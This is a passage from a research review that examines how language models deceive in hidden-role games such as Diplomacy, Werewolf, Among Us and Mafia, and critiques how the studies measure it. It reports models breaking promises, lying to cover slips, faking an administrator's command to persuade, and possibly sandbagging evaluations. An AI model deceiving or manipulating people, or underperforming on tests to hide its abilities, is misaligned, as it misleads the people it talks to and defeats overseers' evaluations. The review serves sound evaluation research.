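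Duffy and colleagues compared o3 with Kimi-K2 to separate negotiation from tactics. With messages, o3 led by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Without messages, it led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). The other players stayed unusually friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, and the researchers suggest that these good relationships held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies.

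The data hardly support this idea. The relevant figure is the change in the lead, which was about 2.5 points. Its standard error, calculated from the two p-values, is roughly 2.8 points, so the true change could be zero. Even if the lead did change, Kimi-K2 might have gained more from talking without o3 losing anything.

Duffy and colleagues also checked how often four of the models kept their promises, using GPT-4o to find the promises and judge whether the next orders fulfilled them. Over eight games each, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 51.2%. CICERO's 0.76% is not directly comparable because it is a share of all messages, not just promises.

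| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10.4% to 29.9% |
| To defend or not attack | 18.9% to 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% to 78.1% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% to 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that models understand the strategic cost of a promise and break the ones that would constrain them most, but it may simply reflect how hard each promise is to carry out. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, as these models often did. To keep a promise of support, it has to write one of the hardest orders in the game, and the researchers report that the models' support orders were often invalid, so some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The three judges agreed 84% of the time on 50 messages, but all were copies of GPT-4o, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o is fairly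 consistent, not that its judgments are correct.

A separate experiment tested persuasion directly. The researchers set up a position in which everyone considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. Lies, sincere apologies and a fake administrator's command to obey all worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Mistral-Small played every recipient, and success meant only that it changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to something milder. The results show that one small model was easy to fool, but not that the lies would have won Turkey any territory.

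All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. A ranking of newer models would be hard to interpret for the same reasons, except that stronger models should make fewer invalid orders, which would make the meaning of their broken promises clearer.

### Which negotiation tactics go with success

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied what successful human players say. They used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages in about 4,000 human games with eight tactics, then compared the tactics a player used each year with the supply centres that player gained or lost.

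| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained that year |
|---|---|
| Discussing moves and plans | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Giving personal thoughts | 0.13 |

Talking about concrete moves ranks first, which is consistent with CICERO getting help with particular orders. But the effect is small, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Programs predicting gains from the tactics were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

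All eight tactics correlate with success, which is also suspicious because players who write more use more of every tactic. Brown and colleagues found that the top 5% of webDiplomacy players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. Li and colleagues report that the correlation remained after they adjusted for how often players used each tactic. They also found that eventual winners used more tactics than losers with the same number of centres, so the correlation isn't only because large powers have more to discuss. But strong players may both write more and move better, so the study can't show that a weak player would gain centres by sending more compliments.

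None of the eight tactics is deception. A false promise to support an attack counts as discussing moves, as a true one does, and a compliment counts whether or not the sender means it. The correlations therefore can't show whether the successful players were honest.

Li and colleagues then had three language models write replies in 1,000 situations from human games. The models' mix of tactics differed from that of human players, and all three used reassurance and personal thoughts less often. Further training on 18,420 human messages brought the models closer to the human mix. The researchers didn't test whether the retrained models won more games. They had picked the training messages from turns in which the player gained supply centres, so the messages could have included successful lies.

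## Whether deceiving more wins more

Even where the rules reward deception, the players who deceive most may not win most. To find out, researchers need to count deceptive statements without relying on who won, then compare the counts with the results. The studies that come closest to this have found a weak link, no link or one that is hard to interpret, and their findings depend heavily on how they labelled the statements.

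### How a statement gets its label

The easiest way to label lies is by the speaker's role, which the game engine records. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, count everything a mafia member says as a lie, even a true statement such as "Alex died last night". Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, used 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf between 12 models to show that role labels can be misleading. A simple text classifier could tell the werewolf side's statements from ordinary villagers' with 88.1% accuracy, but the same method told the village's own special roles, such as the Seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy. Players in different roles talk about different things, so a classifier can tell roles apart without detecting any lies.

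Yuan and colleagues checked claims about who was where against the engine's record, a method that counts honest mistakes along with lies. To exclude the mistakes, a judge has to know what the speaker knew. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has a language model judge each statement from Among Us twice, with access to the player's true knowledge, and keeps the statement only if both verdicts agree. The researchers record the player's side separately, so an impostor's honest statements don't count as lies. The method leaves out statements that mislead without asserting anything false. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to instruct models to lie to get examples.

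Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate players' actions in *Among Us* from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception. It gave very few scores between 3 and 7, so the ratings can be used as yes-or-no labels but don't measure how deceptive an action was.

The last method is to ask the speaker, which should know its own intentions best. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a model that has just spoken in a game of Werewolf states privately whether it was being deceptive, and the other players rate how suspicious they found it. Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76%), but ordinary villagers, who have little to hide, labelled 107 of 150 (71%). Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers reported hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The abstract says werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, and the paper doesn't explain why this differs from 76%,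 so neither werewolf figure is safe to quote alone.

### Evasive talk in 1,100 games

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a text version of Among Us 1,100 times, with four to eight players and varying numbers of impostors. Llama 3.2 controlled every player. Google's Gemini then sorted what players said in meetings into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague language that is misleading but technically true). On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini's labels matched those of human coders 86% of the time, compared with 73% agreement between two human coders.

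Equivocation made up 91.2% of the labelled statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%, and Gemini couldn't classify the rest. None of the three predicted who won. Each extra equivocal statement left the odds of winning unchanged (odds ratio 1.00). The odds were lower with each extra falsehood (odds ratio 0.82), but falsehoods were so rare that this could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

These labels have a serious weakness because the coding scheme has no category for honest statements. In a separate analysis, 98% of the statements were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." A classifier that has to label this sentence a falsehood, a concealment or an equivocation will probably label it an equivocation. Gemini labelled crewmates' statements in the same way, and equivocation dominated there too. Much of the 91.2% is therefore probably ordinary vague talk, and there is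 no particular reason to expect such talk to win games.

Equivocation also rose with the number of players ejected (a correlation of 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger take this as a sign that impostors become more evasive as suspicion grows. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players make more statements of every kind. The researchers used counts of statements to predict wins, and if they also used counts here, the correlation could arise without any impostor changing how it talks. A better test would compare the share of each impostor's statements that were evasive before and after someone accused it.

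### A deception rating made of wins

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play 2,054 games of Among Us, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model a "Deception Elo" for its games as an impostor and a "Detection Elo" for its games as a crewmate. Despite the names, both ratings come only from wins and losses. After each game, an impostor's rating changes by

32 × (result − expected result)

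The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result comes from the usual Elo formula, with the crewmates' average rating as the opponent's rating. An impostor with an even chance of winning gains 16 points for a win, however it won. The rating can't be used to test whether deception wins games, because it counts every impostor win as successful deception.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated much higher than the others as impostors, but smaller models did about as well as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. Team sizes could explain much of this pattern. Each game has two impostors and five crewmates, so a model's skill affects the result less when it plays a crewmate. Crewmate ratings would then be closer together even if the models differed as much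 at detecting deception as at deceiving. The detection rating also counts games that crewmates won by completing tasks.

### Deception by movement

Impostors can also deceive by how they move, which text versions of the game capture poorly. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version in Minecraft, where models see images of a three-dimensional world, walk around, kill, and talk in meetings. Two of the researchers read 48 game logs and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act. A language model then labelled the rest of the games, agreeing with the human labels nearly as well as the two people agreed with each other. For each kind of act, the table shows the correlation between the number of acts in a game and whether the impostors won, across 192 games with two impostors and six crewmates.

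| Act | Correlation with an impostor win |
|---|---|
| Timing a kill to avoid witnesses | 0.43 |
| Fleeing after a kill | 0.41 |
| Deliberately not reporting a body | 0.27 |
| Using a target's own words against them | 0.21 |
| Answering an accusation with another | 0.16 |
| Inventing an alibi | −0.02 |
| Pretending to do a task | −0.07 |
| Stressing one's own honesty | −0.14 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that deception by movement contributes more to winning than deception by speech. But the two highest-ranked acts both involve a kill, and each kill brings the impostors closer to winning. Games with more kills will usually include more of both acts and end in more impostor wins, even if avoiding witnesses achieves nothing. A fairer test would compare careful kills with careless ones.

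Speech also had little chance to affect who won these games. The crewmates won 105 of them, 98 by completing missions and only 7 by voting out the impostors. An alibi mainly protects an impostor from a vote, so alibis probably changed few results. Being able to find victims mattered far more. Impostors given only a first-person view, without a record of where everyone was, killed nobody in ten games. They lost nine and won the other only because time ran out.

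A second experiment compared 12 models. The three best impostors pretended to do a task 12.6 times per game on average, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. Yet in the first experiment, impostors who faked more tasks did not win more often. The most likely explanation is that capable models both fake more tasks and win more, for separate reasons. Models that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates, a role in which faking tasks doesn't help (the correlation was 0.71).

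How much a model lies is just as poor a guide to whether it wins. False statements made up 43.2% of Kimi-K2.5's deceptive acts and 43.5% of Qwen3.5-9B's, but Kimi-K2.5 won 66.7% of its games as an impostor and Qwen3.5-9B won only 36.5%.

### What listeners notice

How much a lie helps a werewolf depends on the villagers who hear it. If they vote almost at random, the werewolf gains little by lying well. If they believe everything, one lie may be enough, and further lies add nothing. In both cases, counting the lies doesn't measure how much they helped.

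The players in WOLF were close to the first case. When they judged a statement deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive 77% of the time, but they missed 43% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive. Overall, they were right 57% of the time. (These figures come from the paper's counts, which don't match its summary.) Speakers had labelled about 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so a player who suspected every statement would have been right more often.

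In WOLF's 100 games, werewolves won 70, villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. WOLF uses the same eight roles as Game Arena. The werewolves' record isn't evidence of skilful lying, because it is no better than the 77% they would win with random voting and no special powers. Agarwal and colleagues don't report whether werewolves that deceived more won more often.

To compare how well models and people deceive, Kao and colleagues ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten seats, two of them mafia, and collected 28 games between human players. GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles hidden, and named two suspects. At least one suspect was mafia in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guesses. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people.

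The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The gap of 6.3 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points even if every transcript counts as a separate game, and the same games appear up to four times, cut off at different days. By the fourth day the order reverses, and the reader finds a mafia member in 78% of the model games and 62.5% of the human ones, though fewer than ten games of each kind lasted that long.

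The models' transcripts were also much longer than the human players'. The models wrote about 110 words per message and roughly 29,500 per game, while the humans wrote about six per message and roughly 430 per game. Kao and colleagues argue that the length didn't overwhelm the reader, because its accuracy rose as it saw more days. But later days also reveal more votes and deaths, which may be better clues than the conversation. The study reports no win rates, so it can't show whether the mafia members that were harder to spot won more often.

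Cui and colleagues found that models' statements contain clues to their roles. Given two examples from each side, five language models could tell a werewolf's statement from a villager's with 61% to 70% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Human raters, who didn't know the roles, found that werewolves over-explained more than villagers. A werewolf that defends itself at greater length may therefore be more likely to reveal its role.

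### Lying under pressure

An impostor has little need to lie until other players suspect it. Once accused, it needs an alibi and is also more likely to lose. Impostors can therefore lose more often in games where they lie more, even if every lie helps, as in this invented set of 200 games.

| | Impostor lied | Impostor didn't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody accused it | won 16 of 20 (80%) | won 56 of 80 (70%) |
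| Somebody accused it | won 24 of 80 (30%) | won 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All games | won 40 of 100 (40%) | won 60 of 100 (60%) |

Lying adds 10 percentage points to the impostor's chance of winning, whether or not the impostor has been accused. But most of the lies come from accused impostors, who are less likely to win, so across all the games, impostors who lie win 20 percentage points less often than those who don't. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, here the accusation, affects both the lying and the result.

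Confounding of this kind could explain why Milkowski and Weninger found no link between deception and winning in the 1,100 games. Equivocation rose with ejections, and crews won more often in games with more ejections, but they did not control for ejections when they tested whether deception predicted winning. Evasive answers could therefore have helped impostors who were under suspicion, even if the test showed no effect.

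Counting lies can also overstate how much deception helps. An impostor that survives until the fifth meeting has had far more chances to lie than one ejected at the first, so a high count can be a result of survival as well as a cause. This may explain some of the positive correlations for spoken deception in the Minecraft games.

Researchers can reduce the first problem by comparing only impostors under similar pressure, but they need to measure the pressure before the lie. If a crewmate exposes a false alibi, the lie has caused the accusation, so comparing only accused impostors would leave out this harm to the impostor's chances.

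### Taking the talk away

Changing the game is more informative than comparing games in which players happened to lie more or less. An early test, *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), used a game in which players search a house for the key that lets them escape, while one of them tries to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors each make a statement and then vote on whom to banish. O'Gara ran the game with and without those statements.

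| Model in every seat | Killer banished, no discussion | Killer banished, with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 33% | 55% |

Discussion gave the killer a chance to lie but hurt the killer overall. With 100 games in each condition, the difference for GPT-3.5 could be due to chance, but the difference for Curie is too large for that. He and colleagues later removed the discussion from Werewolf and found a much larger effect in the same direction.

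The votes suggest that the killer's lies still had some effect. Among Curie's players, those who hadn't seen the murder voted for the killer 22 percentage points more often after a discussion, because witnesses could tell them what had happened. Witnesses voted for the killer less often after a discussion, 70% of the time instead of 82%. The killer's denials are the obvious explanation, but other players' confused remarks could also have caused the drop. Witnesses played by GPT-3.5 always voted for the killer, with or without a discussion. So lying may have helped a killer whose witnesses were easily confused, but honest testimony did more to get it banished.

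O'Gara also found that more advanced models usually did better as killers. They were banished 36% of the time on average, compared with 51% for less advanced models. Both groups killed in front of witnesses about equally often, and the difference was mainly in the votes of players who hadn't seen the murder, so O'Gara attributes it to better deception in discussions. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures, so skill at deceiving didn't simply rise with general ability.

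Removing the discussion silences honest players along with the killer, so it can't isolate the value of a lie. To measure that value, researchers could save a game just before an impostor speaks and play it to the end many times, with the impostor lying in half the runs and making the best honest statement, or staying silent, in the other half. The impostor would face the same pressure in both halves, so the difference in win rates would measure the incentive to lie. *Telling FIBS* already replays situations with an instruction to lie, but only to collect examples of lies. Reliably detecting a gain of 10 percentage points would take about 400 runs of each kind, and the result would apply only to that position and those opponents.

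## Whether a high score certifies the ability to deceive

In 2025, the French startup Foaster.ai ranked seven language models by their results at Werewolf, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came first, winning 96.7% of its games. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5 won "by mastering manipulation and strategic thinking". Google makes a more careful claim for its own Werewolf benchmark. Kelly calls the game a secure environment for safety research, where developers can probe a model's ability to deceive without the stakes of real-world use. Both claims treat a model's results as a werewolf as evidence of how well it deceives.

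### What Foaster measured

In Foaster's set-up, described in *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, one model plays two werewolves and another plays four villagers, including a Seer and a Witch. The Witch has one potion that saves the werewolves' victim and one that kills. Before the first night, the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. Each pair of models played ten games, with each model playing the werewolves in five, for a total of 210 games and 60 per model. So GPT-5 played 30 games as the werewolves and lost at most two.

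Foaster also reports a "manipulation success" rate, the share of days on which the village voted out one of its own. GPT-5's werewolves scored 93% on both the first and second day. Gemini 2.5 Pro came next with 60% and 44%, and GPT-OSS-120B came last with 14% and 0%.

This rate counts every wrong exile, whatever caused it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 60% is no better than chance, because exiling a random player on the first day would remove a villager 60% of the time if the werewolves had killed someone overnight, and 67% of the time if the Witch had saved the victim.

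GPT-5's werewolves nearly always became mayor, so the chance baseline for its 93% is higher than it looks. When five players are alive and both werewolves, one of them the mayor, vote against the same villager, they lose the vote only if all three villagers choose the same werewolf. Villagers voting at random would do that once in 32 games, so a villager would leave 97% of the time.

GPT-5's opponents therefore did about as badly as random voters would have done against a werewolf mayor. GPT-5 may have misled them every day, or much of its success may have come from the mayor's tie-breaking vote. Getting that vote took some deception. In one game, a werewolf ran for mayor promising structure and accountability, but wrote in its private notes that it wanted the office so it could steer eliminations towards villagers.

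### Three premises

To get from a high score to an ability to deceive, one has to accept three premises:

1. A player can't win as a werewolf without deceiving.
2. Models with higher scores got them by deceiving better.
3. A model that can deceive in the game could also do it elsewhere.

The first premise is false as it stands. The blog post *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* describes a game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf between five copies of GPT-5-mini. This variant has a single vote, and some roles can swap players' cards during the night. Alice took a werewolf card and later told everyone that she was now a werewolf. The group still voted out Charlie, who was innocent, and the werewolves won.

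Competent villagers would have voted Alice out, so a benchmark with better villagers would require werewolves to hide their roles to win. But some werewolves do this with very little lying. Foaster describes Grok 4 Fast's werewolves as saying just enough to avoid looking silent, then agreeing with whatever suspicions the villagers already had. Agreeing with a suspicion one knows to be false is still deception, but it is much simpler than inventing a story and defending it. A win against good villagers is therefore evidence of some deception, though perhaps not much.

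### What separates strong models from weak ones

The bigger problem with the second premise is that a model can win more often because it is better at the game in general. GPT-5 had the highest rating in Foaster's benchmark both as a werewolf (1508) and as a villager (1476), a role in which deceiving others rarely helps much. Some of its rivals lost as werewolves through carelessness. After a night without a death, a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro told the village that the Witch had saved Diana. An ordinary villager couldn't have known that, and the GPT-5 villagers noticed at once.

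Avoiding such slips is part of deceiving well, so general ability and deception aren't always rival explanations. But the same care would help a model at many tasks that don't involve deception. Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that when a game has only one hidden side, a model that is good with language can score well without working out what its opponents want. Mittal's version therefore adds a Jester, who wins by getting voted out. Villagers then have to consider a player's motives, because someone acting suspiciously could be a werewolf or the Jester.

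Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the premise more directly, with 21 models and 8,718 games of Among Us. Before and after each meeting, every player privately estimated the chance that each of the others was an impostor. An impostor's deception score for the meeting is

crewmates' average suspicion of it before − their average suspicion of it afterwards

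A positive score means the impostor looked more innocent after the discussion. In games between different models, impostors' win-based ratings correlated at only 0.22 with this score. They correlated at 0.47 with a measure that combines kills and survival, though kills bring an impostor closer to winning by definition. With 20 models, the true correlation behind the 0.22 could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.6, so this is only weak evidence that the ratings and the score are weakly related. It is consistent with the studies that counted lies.

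Games in which one model played every role show more clearly how a win rate can mislead. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models, was the most successful impostor, winning 60% of its games, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 13%. But Llama's impostors faced Llama crewmates, which were the worst at identifying impostors, and Claude's faced Claude crewmates, which were among the best. Win rates also depended heavily on the number of impostors. Against four crewmates, one impostor won 6.5% of games and two won 54.4%.

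In these games, every model's average deception score was negative, meaning that meetings left crewmates more suspicious of the real impostor. Mirakhor concludes that, by this measure, impostors won without deceiving anyone. That conclusion is too strong, because the average can be negative even if many lies succeeded.

Suppose a crewmate thinks there is a 25% chance that Dora is the impostor, and knows that impostors sound innocent 80% of the time and crewmates 90%. If Dora sounds innocent, the crewmate's suspicion should fall to 22.9%. If she doesn't, it should rise to 40%. When Dora really is the impostor, she lowers suspicion in four meetings out of five, yet average suspicion rises to 26.3%. Whatever the numbers, if listeners update their beliefs correctly, their average suspicion of the real impostor can't fall, however well it lies, so the best average score an impostor can get against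 them is zero.

The software also made lying harder than usual, because it checked players' claims about where they had been against its own records and could alert listeners when it detected a lie. Negative scores therefore don't show that the models are bad at deceiving, and without a comparison it is hard to say what a good score would be.

A single transcript can be better evidence of ability than any of these scores. In one of Foaster's games, a werewolf played by Kimi-K2 revealed whom the werewolves had attacked. It then claimed to be the Witch, who would also have known, and wrote privately that the claim would explain the slip while maintaining its cover. The lie was deliberate and well chosen, and it gained the werewolf some time before the real Witch poisoned it. The transcript proves that Kimi-K2 can deceive in this way, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds or whether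 it deceives better than others, which a ranking is supposed to show.

### Outside the game

The third premise matters most for safety, since few people would worry about a model that could deceive only in Werewolf. The case against it is that a model has less to work out for itself in a game, because the prompt supplies a secret, a reason to keep it and a short list of possible moves. Mirakhor's software also gave each impostor an alibi and a choice of three lies, and rejected drafts in which the impostor confessed. A model that wins with this help has shown that it can deliver a lie, but not that it can recognise when a lie would be useful or make one up.

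However, the skills used in Werewolf also apply outside the game. A werewolf has to remember who knows what, keep a story consistent and choose claims that others can't check. People outside a game may also be easier to fool, because they aren't expecting lies. Kelly's case for Werewolf as a safety test assumes that the skills transfer to some extent, since a developer could learn little about deployed models from a skill that worked only in the game.

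A direct test would compare models' scores as werewolves with their scores on a deception test outside the game. Of the studies described above, SOCIALGYM comes closest, but none of its six outside tests measured deception. The premise is plausible, but the results so far don't establish it.

### What a low score shows

One might also hope to use the games to show that a model can't deceive. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* reports an experiment with this kind of use in mind. In the baseline games, Gemini 3 Flash filled every seat. The experiment then replaced only the werewolves with stronger models and replayed the same games with the same night events. Across 133 paired results, the werewolves won 55 with Gemini 3 Flash, 54 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55 with Claude Opus 4.6. The author takes this as some support for the view that leading models can talk sensibly in these games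 but play little better than at random.

The totals are nearly identical, but 41 of the 133 results changed when Gemini 3.1 Pro took over, about half in each direction. With that much luck involved, the test could easily miss a real improvement of up to about nine percentage points. A better liar also has little to gain against a weak village.

A model can also score badly for reasons unrelated to its ability to deceive. It may refuse to lie because its developers trained it to be honest. The prompt may discourage deception, as in AvalonBench, which told even the evil players not to pretend to be other roles. The model may lose through illegal moves, as some did in the MindGames contest. A model that recognised the game as a test of dangerous abilities could also play badly to hide them, which researchers call sandbagging, and its results would look the same as those of a model that couldn't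 do better.

A low score is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a high one, because a model can lose in many ways but is unlikely to beat good villagers in 28 games out of 30 by accident. A score is therefore best read as a minimum for what a model can do.

Researchers can make a low score more informative by trying several prompts, removing format errors and comparing results on the two sides. If a model wins often as a villager but rarely as a werewolf, illegal moves and a poor grasp of the rules are unlikely to explain its losses as a werewolf, though refusal and sandbagging remain possible. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this pattern, since it was the weakest of Foaster's seven models on both sides. But its 14% manipulation rate is far below what random exiles would produce, so something the werewolves said or did must have given them away.

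*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compares models playing Secret Hitler with simple rule-based players and with records of human games. Bauer finds that the models converse better than they plan. A rule-based player can't persuade anyone, so a model that does no better than one gains little from its fluency. But such a result describes the model's performance with the prompts used, and a better prompt might change it.

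### Being able to deceive and tending to

Capability is what a model can do when asked, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model that lies after being told "you are a werewolf, and your team must win" has shown capability. Its lies are little evidence of propensity, because the prompt gave it both the goal and a reason to lie.

The distinction between ability and propensity isn't always sharp. If a Diplomacy prompt tells a model to win but doesn't mention betrayal, a model that breaks its promises has chosen to do so itself. That is some evidence about its propensity to deceive, but only in a setting where everyone expects broken promises. To learn whether a model would deceive a customer or its own developers, researchers have to give it an ordinary task where deception would help but nobody has suggested it.

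*Lying to Win* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The model secretly chooses an object from a list and answers questions about it. The researchers then split the conversation into identical copies and ask about a different remaining object in each. A model that answers "no" in every copy has denied its own choice. GPT-4o never did this, even when the researchers threatened to shut it down.

Yet when GPT-4o played Mafia for Kao and colleagues, its mafia members often went undetected. So the same model can conceal a role when told to and stay consistent in a game where lying would have helped it, and neither result predicts the other. A score of zero in one guessing game is weak evidence that GPT-4o wouldn't deceive anyone in a different situation.

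### Role-play and accepted bluffing

Some researchers would say that a model playing a werewolf isn't really deceiving anyone. Murray Shanahan and his colleagues have argued that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play, in which the model produces what a certain character would say. Cui and colleagues similarly describe talk in Werewolf as "role-prescribed strategic communication". On this view, a model that lies as a werewolf is like an actor playing Iago, the liar in *Othello*, and its lies aren't evidence about its own honesty.

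This is a good reason not to infer propensity from a game, but a weaker reason to doubt claims about capability. Unlike an audience watching an actor play Iago, the villagers don't know who the werewolf is, and its lies can make them vote for the wrong player. A model that can play a convincing liar in Werewolf might play one elsewhere if a user asked it to, or if the conversation suggested that character. The deception would be no less harmful to the person it misled because the model was playing a role.

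Bluffing that everyone has agreed to is usually harmless, but it is still deception under the definition used here, because the bluffer wants others to believe something false. Werewolf players know that some of them will lie, so none of them is entitled to rely on the claim "I'm a villager." One can reasonably conclude that a werewolf who says this does nothing wrong, and perhaps even that the statement isn't a lie.

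The agreement also has limits. Diplomacy players accept that an ally may lie about Burgundy, but the people who played against CICERO hadn't agreed to negotiate with a program that passed for a person. A model that wins by faking a message from the game's administrator has also gone beyond what the other players accepted. Such lies are better evidence about a model's propensity to deceive than ordinary bluffs are, because the model exceeded those limits when playing the game didn't require it. Most people think a model should be free to bluff in Werewolf if it is honest everywhere else.

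### What a sound certificate would need

To support a claim that a model deceives well, a benchmark should report the hidden side's results separately, as Foaster does, because a combined win rate depends mostly on the more numerous villagers. It should also use varied opponents. Foaster's GPT-5 werewolves never faced GPT-5 villagers, which had the best villager record of the seven models, and no model played against people. Mirakhor found that when models stopped playing against copies of themselves, the largest drops in performance were on the impostor side.

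A claim about deceiving people is better tested on people. *Time to Talk* (2025) placed a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in games of Mafia with human players and asked them afterwards which player was the program. That question is worth asking in any such test, because players who recognise the program may vote against it for that reason alone, and its win rate would then understate how well it lies.

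The most useful addition would be a control for everything a werewolf does besides talk. O'Gara and SOCIALGYM's researchers ran games without discussion, and *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) compares silent games of Mafia with games that allow several forms of conversation, using exact win rates for random voting as a baseline. Silence affects the villagers too, so researchers could isolate the effect of the werewolf's messages by replacing only those messages with neutral text, such as "I don't have a strong suspicion yet." The model would still choose its own votes and victims. The table gives invented results for two models.

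| | Wins with own speech | Wins with neutral speech | Credit to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Model B | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

Model B wins more often, but Model A gains five times as much from what it says. Model A's 35% win rate with neutral speech comes from its votes, its choice of victims, luck and the villagers' mistakes. Ranking the two models by wins would put them in the wrong order for anyone interested in persuasion.

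A control player who keeps repeating bland remarks may look suspicious, which would lower the neutral win rate and give the model's own speech too much credit. Taking the neutral lines from real villagers who had little to report would help. The 10 points also include honest persuasion. If Model A won 41% of games when it could make only honest arguments without revealing its role, deception would account for 4 of the 10 points. The experiment also needs to be fairly large, because with 100 games in each condition, the 95% interval around a 10-point difference would run from about −4 to 24.

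Mirakhor's deception score lacks a comparison that the same control would provide. Suppose suspicion of an impostor rises from 25% to 30% when the impostor uses its own words, but to 40% when neutral text replaces them. Its deception score would be −5 points, even though its words kept suspicion 10 points lower than neutral text would have.

None of this tests the third premise, so certifying the ability to deceive would also require giving the same models a deception test outside the game. If game scores predicted results on that test even among models of similar general ability, a high score would be evidence of more than skill at Werewolf. Testing for that relationship takes more models than most studies include. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and more to also separate deception from general ability.

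## What training on wins alone teaches

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training small open models on hidden-role games from SOCIALGYM. Apart from a penalty for unreadable replies, the researchers rewarded the models only for the result of the game. They also tracked how the models' lies changed during training and tested the models in conversations outside the games.

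### Imitation, then practice

Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. It trained on six-player Werewolf, Insider, and Undercover. In Undercover, four players share a secret word, two hold a similar word, and everyone describes their own word without naming it. They tested whether the learning carried over to three held-out games, The Resistance, Chameleon, and Spyfall. In Spyfall, a spy pretends to know a location that the other players know.

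The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winners' turns in 292 games won by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o or Gemma-3-27B. This taught it the required format and some sensible play.

Reinforcement learning followed, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each update of the model went through these steps:

1. Set up 36 deals, 12 for each game. A deal fixes the seating and the roles.
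2. Play each deal eight times. The model in training holds one seat, frozen copies of the imitation model hold its teammates' seats, and Gemma-3-27B plays the other team.
3. Give each play one reward when it ends, positive for a win and negative for a loss.
4. Compare the eight plays of the same deal by calculating an advantage for each.
5. Make every turn the model took in a play more likely if the advantage was positive, and less likely if it was negative. A penalty keeps the model's choices close to those of the imitation model.

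The calculation in the fourth step is

advantage = (reward of this play − average reward of the eight plays) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

The table works it out for some invented results, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Plays won | Advantage of each win | Advantage of each loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
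| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

A win in a deal the model usually loses counts seven times as much as a win in one it usually wins. If all eight plays end the same way, the model learns nothing from them. Because the roles are fixed within a deal, a werewolf's result is compared only with results from the same seat and role, so the model gets no credit for drawing an easy role. But every turn in a play gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

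### What the model gained

The researchers tested the model on 360 deals of the trained games and 360 of the held-out games. Gemma-3-27B was again the opponent, but this time the trained model filled every seat on its own team.

| Qwen3-4B | Wins, trained games | Wins, held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
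| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation helped only on the games it covered. Practice helped on both kinds, but the 54.4% overstates how much, because He and colleagues report the main run at the point where it did best on the held-out games. A second run with the same recipe was back at 38.1% after 180 updates, below the imitation model. They also trained ten models with half as many games per update and tested each at a fixed point. These averaged 45.8% on the held-out games, ranging from 40.6% to 50.8%. About six percentage points is therefore a better estimate of what another run would gain than the main run's 15.

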